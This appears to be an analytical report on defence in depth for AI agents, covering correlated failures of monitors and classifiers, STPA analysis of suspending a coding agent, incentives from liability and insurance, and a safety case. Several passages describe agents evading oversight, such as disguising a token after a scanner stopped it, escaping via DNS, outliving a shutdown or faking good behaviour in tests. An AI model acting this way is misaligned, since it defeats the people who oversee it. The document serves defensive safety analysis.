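Beta is hard to measure because common-cause failures are rare. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers usually know a lot about a component's total failure rate but very little about common causes. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital control systems in nuclear plants, describes a workaround in which analysts grade a system in eight categories, add up the points for each grade and divide by 51,000. The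 resulting beta ranges from 0.1% to 30%. This method makes the analysts' judgements more consistent, but their estimates are still informed guesses.

The beta-factor model also assumes that a shared cause defeats every component. The alpha-factor model drops this assumption and estimates how often exactly one component fails, exactly two, and so on. That probably suits AI safeguards better, since a weakness in a base model shared by two AI monitors might defeat both but leave the firewall intact.

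### What AI protections have in common

The authorised list is an obvious shared cause, but AI protections can have many others:

- Two monitors built on the same base model can misread the same command.
- Two classifiers that learned from the same training data can both miss a kind of attack that the data left out.
- If engineers tune every filter on the same evaluation set, a gap in that set can leave a gap in every filter, and the test scores won't show it.
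- The same staff can repeat a mistake in several places. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the seals off all three new oil plugs.
- A supplier can change or withdraw a model that several protections depend on.
- If managers set every filter's threshold leniently to avoid annoying customers, borderline cases can pass all of them.

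Protections can also fail together simply because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and two filters each miss 5% of the easy cases and 55% of the hard ones. Each filter misses 10% of cases overall, so multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of 1%. The actual joint rate is 3.25%, even if the filters' mistakes are independent within each group.

### Tests of assembled safeguards

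*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports the most relevant measurements for the coding agent. Yang tested a layer of fixed rules and four AI judges on 560 agent actions that a safe system should block. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 1.4% of the actions, and in the test both missed 1.3%.

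Two AI judges did much worse. Each missed 10.5% of cases. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed the same 1.1% of cases, but the overlap was 5.2%. In the beta-factor formula, that corresponds to a beta of nearly 50%, far above the usual range for well-designed equipment.

Yang also converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers. When requests for human review are counted as misses, two judges were equivalent to only about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules plus one judge were equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1. A pair of judges from different companies, OpenAI and DeepSeek, was still equivalent to only 1.26 layers.

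Improving a single layer may not improve the whole set. When Yang added rules for cloud computing, the rule layer's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed.

The results also depend on what happens to uncertain cases. One judge missed 1.4% of the actions if its requests for human review counted as catches, and 9.8% if they didn't. For the coding agent, a request for review at 3 am should count as a catch only if the connection stays blocked until somebody answers.

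This is good evidence for combining fixed rules with an AI judge, but it doesn't prove that the two are independent. The data failed Yang's statistical test for independence. The rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a set of mostly cloud-related tasks they weren't written for. On test cases from another team, pairs of rules and judges were only about midway between complete dependence and independence.

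Yang also found that a supplier can unexpectedly change the model behind a layer. In 50 of 112 batches, one judge ran on a different model version from the one Yang had requested, and usually only a log entry showed the change. A developer that chose two different models for its monitors should therefore check which models are actually running.

Nobody was trying to defeat the protections in Yang's tests, whereas *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested chatbot safeguards with automated attacks. Without safeguards, the main model gave harmful answers in 74% of attempts. Six of the safeguards, tested one at a time, each let through 65% to 75% of attempts. Multiplying the six rates gives about 14%, but the six together let through 57%.

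The product is far too low partly because it counts the model's own refusals six times. Five of the six safeguards made no measurable difference under attack. The researchers had set four of those five to block only 1% of ordinary instructions, and these lenient thresholds may partly explain the result.

The researchers got a better prediction, 47%, by counting only the harmful requests that had got past every safeguard in separate tests, but this was still too low. None of the four pairs of safeguards they assembled performed better than its stronger member alone. Adding a seventh safeguard, a separate classifier, cut the attacks' success rate to about 2%. But that classifier let through only 3% by itself, so the other six contributed very little.

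Stacking the safeguards also made the chatbot less useful. All seven together refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% predicted from separate tests. They refused 23 of the 100 harmless requests even though no single safeguard had refused them. Some safeguards change the text or instructions that later ones receive, so they behave differently together than they do separately.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used small, old models, so their rates are weak evidence about frontier systems. But on a second model that refused more readily, the six safeguards let through 6.3%, compared with a predicted 1.3%. A developer should therefore test the complete set of safeguards and treat any estimate from separate tests as optimistic.

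### An attacker who looks for the gap

A combined miss rate is an average over some mix of cases. In engineering models of redundant equipment, that mix doesn't depend on where the equipment is weak, but an attacker looks for the cases that every protection misses.

Suppose 0.1% of possible harmful requests would get past all three filters. An attacker who tries 1,000 of them at random has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The attacker can then reuse that request until someone fixes the filters. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts.

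A safeguard's miss rate also changes with the attacker. The strongest safeguard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests let through 3% of attempts by one attack program and 19% by another, although the second made only about a thirtieth as many tries. A developer that tested only against the first program would have badly overestimated the safeguard.

The attacker can be the agent itself, as when the OpenAI model disguised a token after a scanner had stopped it. The coding agent's 0.1% is therefore better understood as a rough measure of how long a search would take. Suspending a session after its first forbidden action cuts that search short, which is another reason to do it.

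### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Developers also combine several ways of training a model to behave safely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether these techniques fail independently. Dung and Mai point out that ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in only one in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed together.

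They compared seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) has another AI judge the answers, using written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.
- Debate trains two AIs to argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- Iterated amplification has a person divide a hard task among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the result.
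- Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed kind of system that explains things and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals.

They then considered seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Their summary table gives these results:

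| Failure mode | Techniques prone to it | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model behaves dangerously in situations unlike its training | All except Scientist AI | None |
| The model learns early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
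| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes wider misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Developers refuse to accept the cost | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share almost all their failure modes, which Dung and Mai attribute to the standard training process all three rely on. They consider debate with representation engineering the most promising affordable combination, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. Both could still fail if the model behaves dangerously in unfamiliar situations, and nobody yet knows whether they would work well together in a frontier model.

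Dung and Mai reached these judgements by reasoning from published research and ran no experiments. For example, they argue that a human judge might be unable to follow a debate between much more intelligent AIs, just as a gorilla couldn't judge a debate between people. They describe the analysis as highly exploratory, and it is not entirely consistent. In their table, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to faked good behaviour or collusion, but in the text they suggest that it may be prone to both.

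Their results also aren't enough to estimate beta. Two techniques can share a failure mode without failing in the same cases, and the table doesn't estimate how likely each condition is. It is more useful as a list of shared causes to investigate. For the coding agent, it suggests that the developer shouldn't count RLHF and RLAIF as two independent layers.

Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses, even if they are less reliable on their own. Yang's tests support this. Fixed rules and a fourth AI judge had similar miss rates on their own, but when Yang added each to sets of three judges, the rules caught about four times as many of the cases those judges had missed. That comparison counts requests for human review as misses.

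### Whether extra layers can do harm

Leveson shares Perrow's worry that redundancy adds complexity, and warns that it can also give people false confidence. She, Dulac and Marais retell one of Perrow's examples, a near meltdown at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant flow, and part of the core melted.

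The space shuttle *Challenger* shows the danger of false confidence. Its rocket joints had backup seals, which helped convince managers that a launch in cold weather would be safe. The failure of the main seal caused the backup to fail too.

Protections can also deteriorate together, as they did at Bhopal, where a leak of toxic gas killed thousands of people in 1984. Suppose a plant has five protections that each fail 10% of the time when well maintained. If their failures are independent, all five will fail in one of every 100,000 emergencies. If budget cuts raise each failure rate to 60%, all five will fail in almost 8% of emergencies. An estimate based on well-maintained equipment would still be one in 100,000.

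The coding agent's numbers support part of Leveson's objection. With the shared cause in place, a fourth protection stops only about one more forbidden connection in 1,500. If it creates new ways through more often than that, it makes the system less safe. But Fermi and *Challenger* are individual cases, so they can't show whether extra protections cause more accidents than they prevent. Dulac and colleagues accept that redundancy can work well in fairly simple, loosely connected systems.

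Engineers who rely on defence in depth argue that good layers differ from each other. Nuclear engineers estimate common-cause failures and use different designs to reduce them. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), a study of nuclear control systems, cautions that using different designs never removes these failures completely. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends layers with partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one faulty sensor or component can't defeat them all.

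Layers can also protect against different problems. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) argues that checks on an agent's actions can't fully make up for poisoned information the agent has already taken in, so a developer needs protections at both points. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that overlap makes a second layer less useful, but the layer still helps if it stops something the first one misses.

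This is a good answer to the claim that redundancy is useless, but much of Leveson's criticism still holds, because the value of a layer then depends on how much it differs from the others. The coding agent's gate and firewall run different software but use the same address list. The developer could instead build the gate's list from customers' online registrations and the firewall's from signed contracts. A wrong address would then have to appear in both lists to get past both layers.

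The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats defence in depth as a core principle of risk management. It reports that layered safeguards have progressed but attackers still succeed at a high rate, and it calls current risk management techniques "improving but insufficient". Its glossary defines defence in depth as multiple layers of "independent" safeguards, a definition that two AI judges hardly meet if they share half their misses.

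### Why laws, insurance and culture are not further factors

Regulators, insurers and a company's culture can't stop a particular connection, so they aren't filters like the gate, firewall and classifier. If the developer claims that regulation prevents half of all break-ins, and therefore halves its combined miss rate from 1.07% to about 0.54%, it is treating the regulator as a filter that inspects every connection those three missed and stops half of them.

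Regulation, insurance and culture affect how well people build and maintain the technical protections. If an auditor's checks remove half the wrong entries from the authorised list, the rate of misses from the shared cause falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the combined miss rate falls to 0.57%. If overworked staff stop reporting faults, each protection's independent miss rate might rise from 9% to 20%, and the rate from the shared cause from 1% to 3%. The combined miss rate would then rise to about 3.8%.

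Leveson puts such influences at the highest of three levels of causes. The lowest level consists of the events of the accident, such as an explosion. The middle level consists of the conditions that led directly to those events, such as a badly designed valve. The highest level consists of systemic causes, including production pressure, poor maintenance procedures and overreliance on redundancy. Because a systemic cause can affect many protections at once, it often belongs in the shared part of the calculation.

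Adding culture as a separate factor would also count it twice if the developer measured its protections in normal use, because the results already reflect how carefully its staff maintain them.

Laws and insurance can also reduce the number of times the agent attempts something forbidden. If it attempts 10,000 forbidden connections a year and 1.07% get through, there are 107 breaches. Suppose an insurer refuses to cover the riskiest type of job, and the developer stops offering it. If this halves the attempts, there will be about 54 breaches, even though the protections are no better.

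The developer should therefore state which number each law, policy condition or staff practice is meant to change. For example, having a second person check each new address should reduce the 1% figure for the shared cause, and an auditor can test this by counting the wrong entries that remain.

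## Finding how controls weaken or defeat one another

A control against one hazard can disable a control against another. For example, airliner software stops pilots from reversing engine thrust in flight, which would be dangerous. It relies partly on switches that detect weight on the wheels to tell whether the aircraft has landed. Leveson and Thomas describe a 2012 landing in Moscow in which a Tupolev touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches didn't register it. The software therefore kept reverse thrust locked. The pilots expected it to engage as usual and applied high engine power to stop faster, but the aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

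Layered controls on an AI system can also defeat one another. A team can look for these conflicts in steps three and four of STPA, where it lists the ways each control action could be unsafe and then traces the causes.

### Four ways "stop the agent" can go wrong

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context under worst-case outside conditions. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types, illustrated here with the operators' command to suspend the coding agent.

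| Type | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The controller doesn't act | Operators don't suspend the agent while it is inside a hospital's network |
| The controller acts when it shouldn't | Operators suspend the agent halfway through rewriting a customer's database |
| The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | Operators suspend the agent after it has copied the patient records |
| The action ends too soon or lasts too long | Operators lift the suspension while the agent still holds a stolen key |

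The database example doesn't lead to the hazard of the agent entering an unauthorised system. Leveson and Thomas treat this kind of mismatch as a sign that a hazard may be missing from the list. Here the team should add one, such as "the agent leaves a customer's data half changed".

A full entry includes the controller, the type, the control action, the context and the hazard. The context must describe the true state of the system, as in "Operators don't suspend the agent while it is connected to an unlisted server." It would be wrong to write "Operators don't suspend the agent because they think the server is listed", because that gives a cause, which belongs in step four.

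Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete, meaning that every unsafe control action fits one of them, but the analyst can still overlook a context. They also tell analysts to keep an entry even if a safeguard seems to cover it, which is especially useful for layered controls. Otherwise, the operators' team might ignore late suspensions because the firewall would block the connection, while the firewall's team ignores gaps in the firewall because the operators would suspend the agent.

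### Why the command comes too late

Carlucci and colleagues analyse a case, labelled UCA-4.3a, in which a company's safety and security staff shut down an in-house agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. They highlight two causes. The staff may recognise the problem but have to follow a slow decision procedure, or the warning may be delayed or lost before it reaches them.

Suppose the coding agent enters a hospital's server at 2:00 and the operators suspend it at 2:40. Perhaps the alert arrived at 2:01, but the rules required approval from a manager who was asleep. Or perhaps the operators could act alone, but the alert sat in a queue until 2:39. The harm is the same, but the repairs are different, because a faster alert would save at most a minute in the first case and giving the operators more authority would save at most a minute in the second.

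Carlucci and colleagues write that the same command may also come too late because the warning is buried in routine data or because automated systems have already picked up the harmful output. If the coding agent writes a flawed program and the customer's software releases it automatically, suspending the agent won't recall the program.

A correct command sent on time can also fail to take effect. In Carlucci and colleagues' list, a key issued before a change in permissions may keep working, a program that the agent started may keep running after the agent stops, and a shutdown that needs the agent's cooperation may never finish. Leveson and Thomas warn that controllers often assume an earlier command worked, especially when they get no feedback about it. The operators' screen should therefore show a session as active until independent network logs confirm that its traffic has stopped.

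Mylius gives an example in which the delay is commercial. Staff at an AI company detect an agent trying to send out sensitive code, but they let it finish some high-priority research under closer monitoring. He identifies four contributing causes:

- research deadlines conflict with the security rules
- staff wrongly believe that closer monitoring will prevent the theft
- security staff lack the authority to overrule research leaders
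- decision-makers underestimate the damage from a theft

This hypothetical scenario shows why Leveson and Thomas want analysts to write scenarios instead of lists of single faults. Closer monitoring is a sensible control by itself, but here it makes the company less safe because it gives managers an excuse not to stop the agent.

Step four can produce more scenarios than a team can handle. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 for their small control structure, then used another instance of the model to group them into roughly 30 general types. They didn't rank the types by likelihood or severity because the public record lacks the data. A developer could rank them using its own incident logs.

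### A checklist of causes

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers prompts for step four and sorts causes by where they arise in the control loop. The last column applies its categories to the coding agent.

| Part of the loop | Causes they list | Question for the coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The controller's rules for acting | Missing or outdated constraints, decisions slower than the AI, reluctance to stop a system people depend on | Would operators suspend the agent during the largest customer's product launch? |
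| The controller's process model | Wrong beliefs about the AI's goals or abilities, including an AI that behaves well only in tests | Which limits do staff assume because the previous model had them? |
| The controlled process | An AI that doesn't comply with commands, or changes over time | What does the agent do after a refusal? |
| Commands, sensors and delays | Wrong, missing or late signals, or an AI that tricks the check on who is giving orders | Can the agent block or forge a suspend command? |

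Customers' dependency on the agent is easy to overlook because it grows with the product's success. A suspension is a nuisance to a customer that uses the agent for an hour a week, but when a customer's whole engineering department relies on it, the operators know that a false alarm will bring a call from their chief executive.

Barrett and colleagues tried their checklist on a fictional intelligence agency that uses AI agents to search chats for bomb threats, and found it straightforward to apply. They didn't compare it with another method, so this is weak evidence that the checklist finds the important causes. The analysis also covers only one loop, in which people operate a system containing an AI. They left regulators, company management and groups of interacting agents for later work, so a team would need to extend the analysis to find conflicts between layers.

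Their list also includes safeguards that people abandon after a quiet period, before the safeguards have had time to prove their value.

### How ordinary work can add up to harm

Analysts use STPA to find unsafe control actions. They use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel described in a 2012 book, to find how harm could arise when everyone is working normally. They describe each activity by up to six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. Two activities are coupled if the output of one feeds into the other. The analysts then ask what would happen if several coupled activities were at the poor end of their acceptable range at once.

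Suppose ten reviewers, each working eight hours a day, share 200 code changes a day, which gives them 24 minutes for each change. If agents double the number of changes, that falls to 12 minutes. Meanwhile, developers give the agents slightly vaguer instructions, and the monitor's warnings arrive a little later. Each of these might be acceptable separately, but together they could let a dangerous change through.

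Carlucci and colleagues applied FRAM to an in-house coding agent. They modelled four activities (instructing the agent, writing and running code, reviewing and merging it, and monitoring), plus the infrastructure and policies behind them, and derived four patterns.

In the failure called correlated control drift, several controls loosen together because they are under the same pressures. Staff grant more exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and do not add reviewers as the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but each control was supposed to catch what the others missed, and after some months the same problems can pass through all of them. A policy team that sets the rules for every control can cause this without noticing, and the published frameworks do not name an owner for those rules.

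Monitors tuned to one model can suddenly become mismatched when a company upgrades to a new one. This is most likely when the company gives staff the new model before it has finished testing the model or adapting the monitors.

Over time, the agent's own code can become the standard by which people judge its work. The agent reads existing code, including its own earlier additions, before it writes more, and it may also write tests and documentation. Suppose it habitually tries a second server whenever the first refuses a connection. Eventually, the tests may expect this behaviour and reviewers may consider it the house style, even though it could breach the access constraint.

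The description an agent submits with its code can also influence the reviewer. A reviewer who reads the description first may look for confirmation of it in the code. Carlucci and colleagues point out that more time doesn't solve this, because a careful reviewer can be anchored too. A developer could test a simple remedy by hiding the description until the reviewer has written down what the code appears to do.

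Operational data has not yet confirmed these four candidate patterns. FRAM calls for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents about how the work is supposed to happen. They also used a language model to help suggest the patterns, and discarded some early ones that were unrealistic or were just ordinary software quality problems. They had to drop FRAM's usual assumption that technology varies little, because they were studying an AI agent. FRAM also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, so it is a poor guide to an agent deliberately evading its monitors.

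### When one layer cuts off another's information

The same method applies to courts, insurers and regulators. The analyst lists the actions each can take, then checks whether any of them would deprive another controller of feedback. The conflicts below are inferred from incentives, and their size at AI developers is uncertain.

Liability can discourage people from writing down risks. Suppose an engineer emails her manager to warn that the coding agent's gate and firewall share an address list. If the company ignores the warning and the agent later enters a hospital's network, the hospital's lawyers can use the email to show that the company knew. The company's lawyers therefore have a reason to tell engineers to raise such problems by phone. But then the next safety team may never hear about the flaw, and an auditor will find no record of it.

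Developers also have an incentive to document their tests and repairs, because the records help show that they took reasonable care. The danger is greatest for risks that staff have found but managers don't intend to fix. Strict liability should reduce the problem, since the hospital wouldn't have to prove carelessness, though the email could still matter for punitive damages. A legal duty to keep risk assessments also helps, because a missing record then becomes a violation.

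Insurance can discourage incident reports in a similar way. Suppose the developer pays the first $1 million of each loss, and reporting a break-in adds $200,000 to its next premium. The developer gains from a claim only if the loss exceeds $1.2 million. If 38 of 40 break-ins cost less than that, the insurer may hear about only two. It will then underestimate how often the controls fail, and any advice it gives other clients will rest on the same incomplete record.

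Liability policies commonly require clients to report events likely to lead to a claim, but a near miss on an empty server may not qualify. The insurer could promise not to raise premiums over near misses and have a separate team collect the reports, as successful airline reporting systems keep reports away from the people who impose discipline. The insurer would also need access to a sample of the raw logs, since otherwise a client could report a serious break-in as a near miss.

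A regulator may also see only what the developer chose to measure. Suppose two developers' agents each cause 100 break-ins a year, spread evenly across their sessions. One developer monitors every session and detects 90. The other reviews a random 0.2% of sessions and will probably detect none. The careless developer then looks much safer in the reports, and a regulator that fines companies for each reported break-in would also punish the careful one for monitoring its sessions.

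The regulator can correct part of this by requiring the developer to report the share of activity monitored with every incident count. Carlucci and colleagues list a related hazard, H-3, in which automated components alone filter critical information before a person sees it. They want human controllers to have access to the unfiltered data. A regulator needs the same access, at least through an auditor, because the developer has a strong incentive to choose measures that make it look good.

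### Competition and Anthropic's pause pledge

Competition can also lead a company to weaken its voluntary commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. As quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrow its ability to follow the safety procedures.

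Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the earlier policy already had an escape clause. Anthropic would start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't have equivalent ones. It now starts from a lower level and adds safeguards if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a roadmap of non-binding safety goals.

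Anthropic (2026) says it made the change partly because the capability levels turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models now pass most quick biology tests, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic adds that governments have acted slowly and that one company may be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also told *TIME*, as quoted by Futurism, that unilateral commitments didn't seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

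Williams and Freund report another of Anthropic's arguments. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. The pledge could therefore have suppressed the information it depended on.

Critics focused on trust. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his personal account of the update he led, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise. A critic commenting on the LessWrong version replied that Anthropic employees had said on "more than a dozen occasions" that the policy did bind the company. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises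 worthless.

Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also object that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. But their view became more positive as they studied the policy, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that a company won't keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

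An honest policy is better, but honesty doesn't replace the lost control. Outsiders could have used a clear pause pledge to criticise a company that kept training without adequate safeguards, and optional goals give them less to hold it to. Anthropic may still pause work, as it did with some higher-risk training environments later in the year, but the decision now depends more on its judgement at the time.

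The coding agent's developer will face the same pressure if a rival sells an agent with fewer restrictions. The developer could make its suspension rule harder to drop by writing it into customer contracts, with a notice period for any change. Customers would then have a say, but the hospital whose network is at risk still wouldn't.

### From milliseconds to years

Layers also interfere with one another because they work at different speeds. The table combines published targets and legal deadlines with rough estimates for the gate, the safety team, the insurer and culture.

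| Layer | Action | Time needed | What it can still prevent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | The access gate refuses a connection | Milliseconds | The connection |
| Operational | OpenAI's Control Room stops a research job after a decision | Up to 35 seconds | Further output from the model |
| Operational | Staff assess an alert and pause the activity, under OpenAI's August targets | Up to an hour | Later stages of a slow intrusion |
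| Operational | The safety team withdraws a feature or model | Hours to days | The same fault in other sessions |
| Regulatory | A state receives an incident report | 24 hours to 15 days | A repeat, if officials can act on it |
| Insurance | The insurer changes its conditions at renewal | Up to a year | Continued neglect |
| Cultural | Staff learn that managers welcome bad news | Months to years | Problems that people would have hidden |
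| Regulatory | Illinois's audit duty takes effect after the law passes | About a year and a half | Failures in later models |

A layer that reacts after the harm can still be useful if it sets good terms beforehand. Barrett and colleagues note that a controller too slow to react has to predict, and its predictions about a complex, fast AI may be poor. An insurer that renews a policy once a year might have to anticipate several new models, so requiring general properties, such as a firewall the agent can't change, is safer than approving a list of today's models and tools.

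Slow layers can also delay a repair. Suppose the developer discovers a serious flaw in its model on Monday and has a corrected version ready on Wednesday. If its insurance excludes any model the insurer hasn't examined, and an examination takes two weeks, the developer can keep running the flawed model, release the safer one without cover, or suspend the product, which would make many customers complain. The policy should cover an emergency replacement for a few weeks, provided that the new model has no additional permissions and passes an agreed set of tests.

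Conversely, a fast control can destroy evidence that a slower controller needs, as when the developer deletes a session's virtual machine days before an investigator arrives. An access violation should therefore automatically block the deletion.

### Measurements that would reveal weakening

Regulators can't tell whether controls are gradually weakening from a safety framework that describes them only as the company designed them. Carlucci and colleagues recommend regular reporting of operational figures, which current AI laws generally don't require. The first five rows below are based on their suggestions, and the others address the remaining conflicts.

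| Measurement | Weakening it could reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Share of agent activity that monitors cover | Products or teams that have slipped out of monitoring |
| Time from alert to suspension | Slower decisions or delayed signals |
| Agent-written changes per reviewer, with a second review of a random sample | Reviews that have become a formality |
| Number and age of exceptions to access rules and sandboxes | Temporary permissions that became permanent |
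| Changes to monitoring rules and thresholds | Controls loosened after a quiet period |
| Time between a model's release and the first full test of its monitors | A mismatch after an upgrade |
| Share of safety tests written by the agent | The agent's habits becoming the standard |
| Near misses in the logs compared with those reported to the insurer | Reports suppressed to protect the premium |
| Safety commitments removed or reworded, with reasons | Competitive pressure |

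Average and median response times can hide the slow responses that matter. If operators handle 95 alerts in two minutes each and five in six hours each, the median is two minutes and the average is about 20. Neither figure shows that the agent had six hours to work after one alert in 20. The developer should report the slowest cases separately and investigate each one.

Some of this data, such as a list of current sandbox exceptions, would help an attacker, so Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing combined or redacted figures and giving a designated auditor the full data in confidence. The auditor should check each figure against its limit and compare trends across the controls. If exceptions, review loads and alert delays all rise for three months, the safety team should investigate even if every figure is still within its limit.

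## Writing and judging the safety case

A developer that tracks these measurements still has to decide whether to launch. The board can't weigh the hazards, test results and nine trends separately, so the safety team has to combine them into a safety case, an argument that the board can accept or reject.

Energy, petrochemical and transport companies used to show that a design was safe by following detailed rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules didn't make a company examine the dangers of its own plant. Safety cases grew out of that criticism, and they require the company to examine those dangers itself and explain its reasoning to someone else.

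### The four parts of a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, gave one of the first full accounts of how this could work for AI. They divide a safety case into four parts:

- The objective is the result that counts as safe enough. "The engineers followed the standard" doesn't qualify, because it describes their work and leaves open whether the product is safe.
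- The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the objective.
- The evidence includes test results and expert reports, with details of how people produced them.
- The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, such as the model version, its users and its safeguards.

The reader assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Someone other than the developer reviews the safety case, and the decision-maker uses both the case and the review.

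Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the annual chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event even if it tries. The evidence comes from capability tests, outside attackers and experts who decide which abilities would be dangerous. The scope leaves room for a year of expected improvements in tools and prompts, and for some further training. Once these changes have used up that room, the developer has to write a new case.

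No test could confirm this objective directly. If an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate of disaster is below one in ten million a year would therefore take about 30 million years of operation without one. The one-in-ten-million figure depends almost entirely on the argument that the model lacks the ability to cause a disaster, and the developer of a model as capable as Astra can't use that argument. The developer has to show that its safeguards work or that the model won't use its dangerous abilities, which is much harder.

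Engineers often set out a case in a notation called claims, arguments, evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and the argument explains why the evidence supports it. For the coding agent, one branch might look like this:

- **Claim:** a session can't connect to an address that isn't on the list.
- **Evidence:** engineers tried 50,000 unlisted addresses from inside a session, and none of them connected.
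- **Argument:** the tests covered every kind of traffic the agent can send, and the test firewall had the same settings as the live one.

The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out and often the most revealing. If the engineers had tested only web traffic, they could still report 50,000 failed connections, but the agent might get out through DNS, as OpenAI's model did in September. Writing the argument down forces somebody to check whether the tests covered other routes, such as DNS.

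Published AI safety cases sometimes omit the argument linking evidence to a claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) identifies a template that attaches evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack.

### A case for the coding agent

The scope should be narrow. This case covers one version of the model, working on ordinary coding tasks for customers whose identities the developer has checked. Sessions have no internet connection unless a customer registers a system. Security firms that attack their clients' networks need a separate case. This one expires after six months.

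The objective is that the agent enters fewer than one unauthorised system a year on average, and that no data leaves any system it does enter. The developer's original design, in which three protections shared one address list, would not meet this objective, since 10,000 forbidden attempts a year would lead to about 107 breaches. Before making the safety case, the developer would have to keep most sessions offline, build the gate's and the firewall's lists from different records, and measure again. The case below assumes that it has done so.

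Five claims together support the objective:

- **Connection:** a session can reach only the addresses on the authorised lists.
- **Listing:** every listed address belongs to a system that the user and the developer have authorised.
- **Purpose:** the agent uses each listed system only for the job the customer registered it for.
- **Containment:** if the agent breaks into a system anyway, an automatic block suspends the session before data leaves.
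- **Upkeep:** the other four claims will stay true for as long as the case is in force.

The purpose claim is easy to forget, but it is necessary because the connection claim and the listing claim would both still hold during a break-in at a listed code library.

The table sets out the controls that the case relies on.

| Control and layer | Claim | Evidence | Owner | Shared with other controls | What voids the claim |
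| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gate and firewall (design) | Sessions reach only listed addresses | Attack tests on the live settings, independent connection logs | Head of infrastructure | The same cloud provider hosts both | An unreviewed change to firewall or DNS settings, or a more capable model |
| Authorised lists (operational) | Every entry is authorised | Monthly check of a random sample against ownership records | A named member of the safety team | The gate, the firewall and the classifier all use list data | A customer sells a listed system, or a sample contains a wrong entry |
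| Session keys (design) | Each key works for one system and one job | Automated attempts to misuse keys | Head of security | The key service also sets the agent's other permissions | A key works outside its task or after its session |
| Automatic block (operational) | A forbidden action suspends the session before data leaves | Timed drills with staged break-ins | Head of operations | It reads the same activity records as the alerts | A drill in which data gets out |
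| Published framework and audit (regulatory) | The developer can't quietly drop a control | The auditor's report, including what the auditor couldn't see | Chief compliance officer | The auditor depends on the developer's logs | The auditor loses access, or the framework drops the promise |
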